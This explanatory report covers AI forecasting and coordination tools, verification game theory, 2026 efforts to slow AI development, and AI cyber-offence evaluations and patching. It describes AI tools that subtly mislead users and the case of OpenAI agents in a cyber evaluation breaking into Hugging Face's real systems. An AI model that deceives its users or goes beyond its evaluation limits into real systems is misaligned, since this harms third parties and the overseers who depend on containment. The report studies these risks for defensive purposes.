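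These accounts come mostly from people who sell forecasts. They are reasonable evidence that traders use forecasts, but they include no example of a policy that the British government changed because of a forecast. To find out whether forecasts improve policy, someone would have to compare similar decisions made with and without them, or at least ask officials to write down their plans before seeing the forecast.

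Human forecasting has long had this problem. Finnveden guesses that its methods, such as putting probabilities on important questions and keeping score, are useful but not useful enough to spread through competition. A skilled forecaster with no banking experience can't easily outcompete bankers, so banks don't have to copy the forecaster's methods. People already in a profession could adopt them anyway, but professional cultures change slowly.

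He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily than human forecasting. AI developers already measure their systems with numbers, so asking for a probability and scoring it needs no change of culture. Organisations will also have a strong reason to switch to AI systems, which will eventually have many other advantages over human experts. He calls this a best guess and says he doesn't know much about why human forecasting failed to catch on.

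Finnveden's explanation fits the early customers. A hedge fund that ignores a good forecast loses money to competitors that use it. A health ministry has no competitor that could replace it, and although voters may eventually punish its mistakes, they will often find it hard to tell whether a better forecast was available. The explanation is therefore more convincing for finance than for the public officials whose decisions matter most in the argument for epistemic tools.

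Finnveden also suspects that working with governments involves more friction, so he leans towards improving the tools elsewhere first. He wants AI companies to start using the tools internally, because those companies will have the most powerful models and will make some of the most important decisions. A good demonstration might encourage the companies to invest, but he is unsure whether it would change minds or whether people would just go by their general impression of how clever the latest model is.

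*The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests people who work on AI safety as another group of early users. Politicians are hard to persuade, but AI safety workers already take forecasts seriously and could quickly use them in grantmaking and AI policy. But most of their questions would be about AI progress, where forecasters have the worst record.

### Tools that mislead and tools that outstay their welcome

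People could trust bad tools as well as ignore good ones. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, which Forethought published in April 2026, describes the danger of "epistemic misalignment", where a tool steers people away from the truth without their noticing. This could happen when developers can't check a system's answers and instead train it on a substitute, such as whether users found an explanation helpful. The system might then learn to give explanations that feel satisfying whether or not they are true. Developers could use another AI system to check the answers, but they would have to make sure that its errors didn't compound as they trained later systems.

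Forethought worries most about conceptual research. For example, people might rely on a subtly wrong theory of consciousness and mistreat digital minds that can suffer, or give enormous power to ones that feel nothing. It worries less about forecasting, because forecasts can be checked against events. The exception is very long-range forecasting, where the outcome comes too late to help. Many of the questions on which a government would most want advice are long-range ones.

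Part of Forethought's reply is to start researching how current tools fail and which training methods reward truth even when nobody can check each answer. Finnveden proposes a more specific test, in which one team tries to make an AI system's medium-range forecasts as subtly misleading as possible and researchers see whether people who take its advice notice. If those people end up with terrible forecasts, developers should assume that an AI system with hostile goals could also mislead them about the long term.

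Another danger is trust lock-in. A mediocre tool that arrives early could be hard to replace, because people adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that everyone uses. Its owner would have a commercial reason to make it produce output that promotes it and disparages its rivals. Someone with a political agenda could also present a biased tool as neutral. Forethought thinks this matters most for tools that track misinformation, since a widely trusted tool for judging what is true would have enormous influence.

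Its main remedy is to make tools open to inspection, so that people who disagree about whether a tool is trustworthy can see how it reached its conclusions. It also proposes that organisations without a profit motive build them. If these organisations lack the money, they could instead publish evaluations of other people's tools, which might cost less and would still put pressure on the larger developers.

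Forethought doubts that building tools earlier makes lock-in worse, because some tool will be first anyway, and if cautious people stay out, the advantage goes to someone less cautious. This is a good reason for careful developers to take part. In some cases Forethought also favours encouraging officials to adopt a tool before it is very good. The argument supports this less strongly, because a government department that has built its procedures around one supplier may keep that supplier for years.

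Decision-makers could also trust a tool for good reasons and then rely on it for questions its record doesn't cover. For example, a ministry might adopt a forecaster because of its excellent record on four-month questions and then ask it about the next 15 years. The record provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts that far ahead. Developers could partly guard against this by publishing a separate record for each time horizon and leaving it blank where they have no results.

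People might still use an AI system with no track record if it argued well enough. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations show that an appeal persuaded people, but a false appeal could work just as well. An AI adviser that can persuade a reluctant minister to prepare for a pandemic could presumably use some of the same skills to dissuade her.

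Finnveden hopes that developers can make AI better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. In a test he cited in 2024, the models of the time were significantly better at persuading people of true things. But it is much easier to measure whether a model has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true, so ordinary commercial training could have the opposite effect. He suggests asking people questions after they have discussed related ones with an AI system. If the conversation systematically makes their answers worse, the system may be misleading them, even if it seemed helpful.

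## Can AI negotiation and verification tools produce agreements that would otherwise fail?

Coordination tools are meant for cases where two governments accept a warning about AI but neither trusts the other to stop. Whether these tools can help depends on why parties sometimes fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all.

The best-known analysis comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting, so both would do better to accept the eventual outcome without fighting. A full explanation of a war therefore has to show both that a leader expected to gain from it and why the two sides didn't find a deal that both preferred.

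### Why deals fail

Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 40 from fighting. Any division that gives both of them more than 40 is better for both than a war.

One reason they might miss such a deal is that each has private information and a motive to lie about it. Suppose A is either strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance, and B thinks the two are equally likely. A strong A expects 60 from war and a weak A expects 20. B could offer slightly more than 60, which A would always accept, and keep almost 40. If B instead offered slightly more than 20, a weak A would accept, leaving B almost 80, but a strong A would fight, leaving B with 20 on average. The low offer is worth about 50 to B, so B makes it despite the even chance of war. A strong A can say that it is strong,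 but B has no reason to believe it because a weak A would say the same thing.

Another reason is that the parties can't commit to keeping an agreement. Both may know of a deal they would prefer to war, but one of them would have a reason to break it later, and no higher authority could stop it. Fearon explains preventive wars this way. A rising power could promise not to exploit its future strength, but a declining power can't hold it to that promise and may attack while it still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to AI and considers commitment the more serious problem. A country about to build a far more powerful system could promise to share the benefits, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it had the system.

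Finally, the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide, as in Fearon's example of which prince sits on the throne of Spain. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, since the parties could usually compensate the loser, bring other issues into the deal, or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. For example, two claimants could draw lots for a throne, but the loser might then fight anyway.

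### What each tool could fix

Automated negotiation probably helps most when a dispute looks indivisible but isn't. AI delegates might find a package that compensates the party giving up the most, for example by combining limits on AI training with trade concessions. But faster bargaining doesn't give the parties a reason to be honest, and a weak party could instruct its delegate to claim that it was strong.

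Confidential processing deals with part of the private-information problem. A strong A might be willing to prove its strength but fear that showing B its weapons would help B counter them. An AI inspector that both sides trusted could examine the weapons, report only that A was strong, and delete everything else. B would then make the higher offer. If A refused the inspection, B could reasonably suspect that A was weak.

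This works only if the inspector examines the weapons directly. If it relies on what A tells it, confidentiality still prevents leaks, but A can lie. The same applies to AI developers, who might be asked to show how close they are to automating their research. A system could settle the question by reading a company's original training records, but not by reading a summary the company wrote.

Treaty verification helps when parties can't otherwise commit to an agreement, because a party is less likely to break a promise if others will notice and respond. Forethought suggests that sufficiently robust AI systems might also enforce some treaty provisions. However, verification works best on promises about present conduct. Inspectors can check whether a company is training a forbidden model today, but not whether it will share its profits or refrain from threatening its neighbours in five years.

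### Two developers and an inspector

A simple example shows how good verification would have to be. Two AI developers each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Without inspections, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.

Now suppose inspectors catch a cheater with probability *q*. When they do, the rival starts racing too and the cheater gets only 1. Cheating is then worth

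*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 4 = 4 − 3*q*

on average. Holding back is worth 3, so neither developer gains by cheating as long as *q* is at least 1/3. Inspectors who miss most violations could still sustain this agreement.

The required chance of detection rises quickly with the payoff from winning alone. If that payoff is 10, the expected payoff from cheating is 10 − 9*q*, and *q* has to be at least 7/9, or about 78%. If it is 100, *q* has to be at least about 98%. An inspection system that is good enough for an ordinary commercial race could therefore be nearly useless in a race for a technology that both sides expect to give the winner lasting dominance.

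Inspectors also have to catch the cheater in time. If they have a 10% chance of noticing the cheating each month, they need four months to pass the one-third threshold and 15 months to pass the 78% one, so a developer that could win the larger prize within a year would still gain by cheating. If false alarms end an honest agreement one time in ten, the value of holding back falls to 2.8 and the one-third threshold rises to 40%.

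Verification tools don't help if one side prefers an open race to mutual restraint. Suppose the stronger developer values an open race at 3.5 and mutual restraint at 3. It would reject restraint even if inspections were perfect. A negotiation tool might help here, because the weaker developer gains 2 from restraint and could transfer 1 of that to the stronger one, leaving both better off than in the race. If the stronger developer valued the race at 6, it would need a transfer of more than 3 to prefer restraint, which is more than the weaker one gains.

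Verification also doesn't get an agreement started. A developer that expects its rival to race will race too, however good the inspectors are. Each must believe the other is ready to hold back, which takes a public signal or a first move that neither would make lightly.

A developer will not let in an AI inspector that its rival might hack, so good information security may have to come before verification. Forethought also notes that strong security could keep powerful models from spreading, which would make it easier for the remaining developers to agree not to race. Coordination tools therefore need at least some cyber defences, and it would make little sense to build all coordination tools before any cyber defences.

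### What experiments have shown so far

The most substantial experiment on AI mediation concerns political opinions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine, which acts like a mediator who meets each party privately before making a proposal.

The 5,734 participants were adults living in Britain, who usually worked in groups of five. Each member privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions. Another predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used those predictions to run a simulated election among the drafts. The members then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used these criticisms to produce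 revised versions.

In one part of the study, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator, with some training and a cash bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's lead over these amateurs was modest, and the groups could not criticise the human statements and see them revised.

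People also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a three-to-two split scored 20 and a unanimous group scored 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to roughly one person changing sides in every five groups. In the first large set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

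Reading other people's views doesn't seem to explain the increase in agreement, because agreement did not rise when 372 participants read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. The machine's revised statements also reflected minority views. In groups that disagreed at the start, minorities made up 29% of members, and the revised statements gave their views a weight of about 36%.

But the benefit may come from private mediation in general rather than from AI specifically. The researchers found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, although this was an exploratory analysis. In that case, the main advantages of AI are speed and cost. The machine produced a statement in seconds, while a person took several minutes, and it could in theory take in hundreds of opinions.

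Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, and the overall results were similar. There was some evidence of a shared shift in opinion across all the groups on five of the nine questions, including prison numbers and asylum policy, but opinion on Brexit didn't move.

None of this tests the hardest problems in Fearon's analysis. The participants were strangers discussing public policy, with little to gain by lying about their opinions and no promises to keep afterwards. The machine can't check facts, so it would not have detected a weak country exaggerating its strength. The study is good evidence that AI can help people find words they can all accept, but much weaker evidence that it could help two rivals disarm.

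Later work has not closed this gap. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that there is plenty of speculation and demonstration but relatively little empirical work on whether such systems succeed. A more relevant experiment would give negotiators real money and secret minimum terms, so researchers would know in advance which pairs could reach a deal. They could then measure how many of those pairs reached a deal only with an AI mediator's help, and how many deals held once one side had a chance to cheat.

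### Were tools or will missing in 2026?

Several attempts in 2026 to slow AI development offer a rough test outside the laboratory. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, which warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow down together. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

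Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wanted outside evaluators to have employee-like access to AI companies, companies in democracies to agree on common limits, and governments to seek a wider agreement that included China. He also warned that authoritarian governments might secretly break such a deal.

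Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might raise the chance of catching a company that breaks the accord, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported it as a promise to "self-police".

The United States and China also agreed to hold talks on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed never to launch a major military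 operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no arrangement for verifying compliance.

Such a promise would be very hard to verify, since an army could remove the human approval step from its software without any outward sign. But neither leader wants a machine to start a war by accident, so each has a reason to keep the promise whatever the other does. That is why the promise required little from coordination tools, and also why it did little to slow the race.

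#### The case that tools were missing

The letter is fairly direct evidence that people inside the companies see a shortage of tools. Its signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They have an interest in blaming the lack of tools instead of their companies, but they also know better than most outsiders what a slowdown would involve.

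Pachocki's own proposal from November lacks a measure that reliably tracks the capabilities people are worried about. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), citing TechCrunch, describes the plan, in which companies would stop at an agreed score on a common measure until they could monitor their models well enough. The measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A company would have to trust its rivals' figures, which probably means outside audits. But Pachocki concedes that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a company could pull ahead while respecting the limit, even if inspectors had verified its score.

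Anthropic also seems to have a commitment problem. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises one of them as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build its successor. Yet Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic has itself adopted a wait of only 14 days. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that would accept a long delay if everyone else had to, but only a short one on its own.

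#### The case that will was missing

The American government doesn't need a new AI tool to slow American companies. Fearon's commitment problem arises between countries because no authority stands above them, but the government has authority over companies. Congress could pass a law, send in human inspectors and fine anyone who cheated. Diario TI reports that Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to bank supervision, which existed long before AI. If lawmakers don't act, it is more likely because they disagree about the danger or don't want to give up the benefits.

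US political and AI industry leaders clearly disagree about the goal. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, while Amodei says that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A mediator could help them find a compromise, but they haven't overlooked a deal they all want.

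Relations with China support the same conclusion. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Bessent argued afterwards that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal to slow down a "Cold War tactic". Both governments are behaving as if, like developers in the two-developer example, they value winning alone very highly or even prefer an open race. An agreement would need extremely reliable verification in the first case, and verification would be useless in the second.

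An American AI slowdown might not need China's agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the United States might lose less of its lead than people expect. These are one analyst's estimates of something difficult to measure. If they are about right, the American government could slow AI development somewhat without verifying what China does, and the lack of an international treaty is a weaker excuse for not trying.

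#### Which explanation fits better

The evidence mostly suggests that the obstacle to a slowdown within the United States is a lack of will. Better measures of AI capability would help regulators write a sensible law, but Congress could require audits and waiting periods with the tools it already has.

It is harder to tell whether the United States and China lack the tools for an agreement or the will to reach one, because missing tools can reduce the will to negotiate. A president who thinks China would cheat undetected has little reason to put political effort into a treaty, and he may describe his reluctance as a wish to win. Looking at whether governments fund verification research could help separate the two explanations, since a government that wanted an agreement and lacked only the means to check it should be eager to do so. An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods are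 small steps in that direction, well short of the effort requested in the July letter.

Even if political will was the main obstacle in 2026, there is good reason to build prototypes early. A serious accident could make leaders want an agreement almost overnight, and they would then need a verification system that engineers had already tested and both countries had some reason to trust. This argument gives less reason to expect the prototypes to reduce much risk before leaders want an agreement.

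### How coordination tools could do harm

Tools that make agreements easier also make harmful agreements easier. One of three dangers Forethought names is that they could help a small group take power and keep it at everyone else's expense. People planning a coup face the same problem as countries negotiating a treaty, because each plotter has to worry that another will back out or inform on the rest. A system that let them monitor one another and enforce their bargain would remove one obstacle to a coup.

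When rival companies agree to limit what they produce, they usually form a cartel, which is why Amodei thinks AI companies may need limited exemptions from antitrust law before they can cooperate on safety. An agreement to slow AI development could also protect the largest companies from new competitors. Publishing the terms and letting outsiders inspect compliance would make such protection harder to hide, but confidential negotiation tools work against that openness.

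Forethought's second worry is extortion. A threat to release a pathogen unless a government pays is less frightening if everyone knows the person making it would rather back down. If that person could hand the decision to an AI system that was certain to carry out the threat, the threat would become credible. Others would then have a reason to bind themselves first, perhaps by committing never to pay. If both sides committed before learning of the other's commitment, the system would carry out the threat even though nobody wanted it to.

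The third danger is that people commit themselves too early. Suppose governments used AI enforcement to fix permanently who controls advanced AI, or what rights digital minds have, and later found they had made a terrible mistake. The better the enforcement worked, the harder the mistake would be to correct. Ordinary treaties are less reliable, but governments can renegotiate or leave them.

Agreements with expiry dates would reduce this risk, as would rules that let the parties revise the terms when they learn more. Anthropic's recent measures are of this kind, since Amodei presents them as experiments rather than permanent commitments. But a developer that knows an agreement will end in a year has less reason to trust its rival during that year, and may start preparing for the next race before the current pause is over.

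## How close are AI-enabled cyber threats, and how fast can defences be put in place?

Engineers can build a treaty-verification prototype and keep it until leaders want an agreement, but a cyber defence is worth little if it comes after the attack. The argument for building defences first therefore depends on how the threat's arrival time compares with the date when a defence comes into effective use. A threat arrives when someone who could do serious harm with a dangerous capability has it. When a defence comes into use depends on its lead time, which is the time from the start of work to effective use, including adoption.

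AI systems capable of many kinds of cyberattack already exist. The companies that have them limit who can use them, so when the threat arrives now depends mainly on how long those limits hold and how quickly other developers catch up.

### What AI systems can already attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures cyber skill partly with self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then works out the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

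In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Over a year, the tasks would become about 2.8 times as long at the slower rate and almost six times as long at the faster rate. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* left open whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

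The test is now too easy for the best models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can't tell how long a task it could complete. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which makes models easier to compare over time but lowers their scores. The task lengths could be too high or too low, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

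AISI's cyber ranges are closer to a real attack. Each range is a simulated network that a model has to take over through a long series of steps. The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. By May, a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

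These test networks are easier targets than many real ones. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, no defensive software is running, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The results are good evidence that AI can attack small, poorly defended networks without human help, but weak evidence about whether it could attack a bank with a full-time security team. Plenty of real organisations are probably more like the test networks than the bank, though.

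OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classed its own model, GPT-6 Astra, as the first with "Critical" cyber capability. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that use real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

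OpenAI made this judgement itself, and a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems. But OpenAI had some reason not to exaggerate, because the classification obliged it to strengthen its safeguards before release. The browser and operating-system tests also measured only whether Astra could break the software, not whether a security team would have noticed and stopped the attack.

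In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved and that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. It paused some training for two weeks and later built decoy tests modelled on the incident. Without those safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. AI-enabled cyber threats can therefore arrive before criminals obtain a capable model, so restricting access protects outsiders only if the developer can also contain its own agents.

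### The defender's head start

A developer whose model has a dangerous new cyber capability can give selected defenders access before anyone else. The defenders then have a head start until the same capability appears in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once such a model is released, its developer cannot monitor or ban users or withdraw the model, and users can often remove its safeguards.

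AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated this head start at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate is based on GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI tested, which was released in June. On the self-contained tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

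If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warns against using its estimate this way, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and open-weight developers may not match it as quickly. The seven-month figure also comes from only a few simulated networks, so AISI treats it as weaker evidence.

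UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model released on 16 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found it significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 and helped with offensive work without refusing. The test does not settle how large the gap is, because Kimi K3 came out only a little over three months after Mythos Preview and would be expected to trail it even if the gap were four months.

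Attackers could benefit sooner than the estimate suggests. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. These models are also cheaper to run than Opus 4.6. A full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's weaker model for the price of one with Opus.

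Restrictions by one company also do nothing to stop another from developing the same capability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks cyber skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, so a developer could produce a dangerous model without intending to. Defenders' head start lasts only until the least careful developer with the same capability releases its model, and they may have no head start at all against a government that can build its own.

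### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

During their head start, defenders have to do much more than find flaws. Someone has to confirm each flaw is real, write a fix and distribute it, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it.

AI has made finding software vulnerabilities much faster. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws fixed in the browser during 2025. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla later found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox.

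Confirming flaws takes longer because people still do most of the work. Anthropic sends many of the flaws its models find in open-source software to six outside security firms, which reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers, the often unpaid programmers who look after the software. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard, its models had produced 37,966 possible flaws. The firms had reviewed 6,376 and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers, which left about 28,000 still to be reviewed. Even if the firms did all their reviews after Anthropic's defensive programme began in April, they averaged only about 900 a month, and at that rate the backlog would take about two and a half years to clear. The most serious flaws should be confirmed sooner because Anthropic puts them first.

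Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). But by then maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The average presumably includes only flaws that had been fixed, so it leaves out the slowest cases and understates how long fixes take.

After that, users need time to update. By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available if that happens sooner. These periods reflect how long the industry thinks users should get, but don't measure how long they take. Anthropic's dashboard lists a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and Anthropic cautions that the fix may not be widely installed. Attackers can also study a released fix to learn where the flaw was. Astra got a perfect score on a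 test of building attacks from known flaws, although OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. An organisation that installs updates slowly may therefore be in more danger after a fix comes out than before.

The table combines these steps for three invented cases. The two weeks to find a flaw, the two weeks for a quick fix and the 45 days to install it come from the figures above, and the other numbers are assumptions.

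| Step (days) | Company fixing its own online service | Open-source project with a prompt maintainer | Open-source project with an overloaded maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Confirm it | 7 | 14 | 90 |
| Write the fix | 14 | 14 | 90 |
| Distribute and install the fix | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 36 | 87 | 239 |

A head start of four to seven months is about 122 to 213 days. The company finishes well within that time, partly because it runs the service on its own servers, so nobody else has to install anything. The prompt maintainer's users are also protected in time. The overloaded maintainer's users are exposed for 26 days even with the longest head start, and for almost four months with the shortest.

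Better flaw-finding AI would barely help them, because even finding the flaw instantly would cut the total only from 239 days to 225. If extra staff halved the time for confirming and fixing the flaw, the total would instead fall to 149 days, soon enough for a seven-month head start but not for a four-month one. Installing can also be the slowest step. If a hospital needed 180 days to install the prompt maintainer's fix, the whole process would take 222 days, which is also too late for the longest head start.

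AI can also help fix vulnerabilities, at least where a company controls its own code. Anthropic says that in the three weeks after it released a security tool to business customers, they used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. AI seems to help much less with installing fixes, since a hospital, for example, still has to decide when it can safely take a system offline. If AI leads software companies to release many more fixes, the hospital will have to make that decision more often.

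The example so far follows a single flaw, but an attacker can choose among all the flaws in a system. Suppose attackers could find ten flaws, and defenders have a 90% chance of closing each one in time. If those chances are independent, defenders have only about a 35% chance of closing all ten (0.9¹⁰). Raising that to 90% would require about a 99% chance for each flaw. Defenders therefore have a reason to spend part of their head start on protections that don't depend on any particular fix. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, login systems that require more than a password, and thorough logs that help defenders notice an intruder.

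### What early access has achieved

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners, mostly companies and other organisations that maintain essential software, early access to Mythos Preview. In the first month they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Partners often fix their own software without announcing it, so, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes, outsiders can't tell how many of these flaws have been fixed.

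Outsiders can track the patching of open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives figures showing that, by 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported vulnerabilities, or 6%. By 2 November, they had patched 629 of 5,087, or 12%. The share patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100.

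Critics think even these numbers make the programme look better than it is. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings and calls this "a staggering failure". According to KIberblick, the 217 are flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, while the 629 include every fix that Anthropic knows a maintainer has released. Measuring fixes against all 37,966 findings is also harsh, because maintainers have not been told about most of them. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has a commercial interest in the comparison, as does Anthropic.

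VulnCheck's criticism of the quality of the findings is harder to dismiss. Garrity, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, rated six as low severity and not yet judged the other nine. Anthropic says that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the total. The confirmed findings also include real bugs that somebody had already reported or that maintainers don't plan to fix, and each of those reports takes some of a maintainer's time.

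VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. This suggests that many of the flaws were not very useful to criminals. However, the figure mostly reflects attackers who didn't have a model as capable as Mythos Preview. If the head start is working, there should be few attacks during it, so we can't infer from this figure how many there will be afterwards.

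OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives defenders access to the company's most capable cyber models. Its open-source branch tries to spare maintainers some of the work. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the first week, when the security firm's engineers used the models to find hundreds of bugs in 19 projects. They filed 51 issues and submitted 64 proposed code changes. An engineer checks every finding before a maintainer sees it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI said the five-day effort led to dozens of merged patches. The share of flaws fixed is unclear. Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Patch the Planet to strengthen open-source software security* says 19 of the 51 issues were fixed, but it may have confused this figure with the number of projects.

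KIberblick runs a much smaller scanning service and checks every finding before reporting it. It says it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and that 80% now have fixes. Both results were reported by the organisations that did the work, and it may be impossible to keep getting dozens of experts to clear their schedules for a week. But both results fit the dashboard's figures, since maintainers seem to fix many more flaws when someone else has already checked them.

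OpenAI and Anthropic have reached a similar view. OpenAI says that finding vulnerabilities used to be the bottleneck, and that defenders now have more vulnerabilities than they can handle. Anthropic plans to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the fixes.

### Does cyber defence need philanthropic money?

Events have supported Moorhouse's objection that the cybersecurity industry leaves outsiders little to add where companies are protecting their own systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* describes a $5 billion effort by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, with 20,000 engineers and early customers that include JPMorganChase and Visa. The $5 billion is 50 times IFP's estimate of yearly spending on technical research into AI misuse and misalignment. OpenAI has also committed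 $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak over six months. A charity that paid for one more flaw-finding tool would probably make very little difference.

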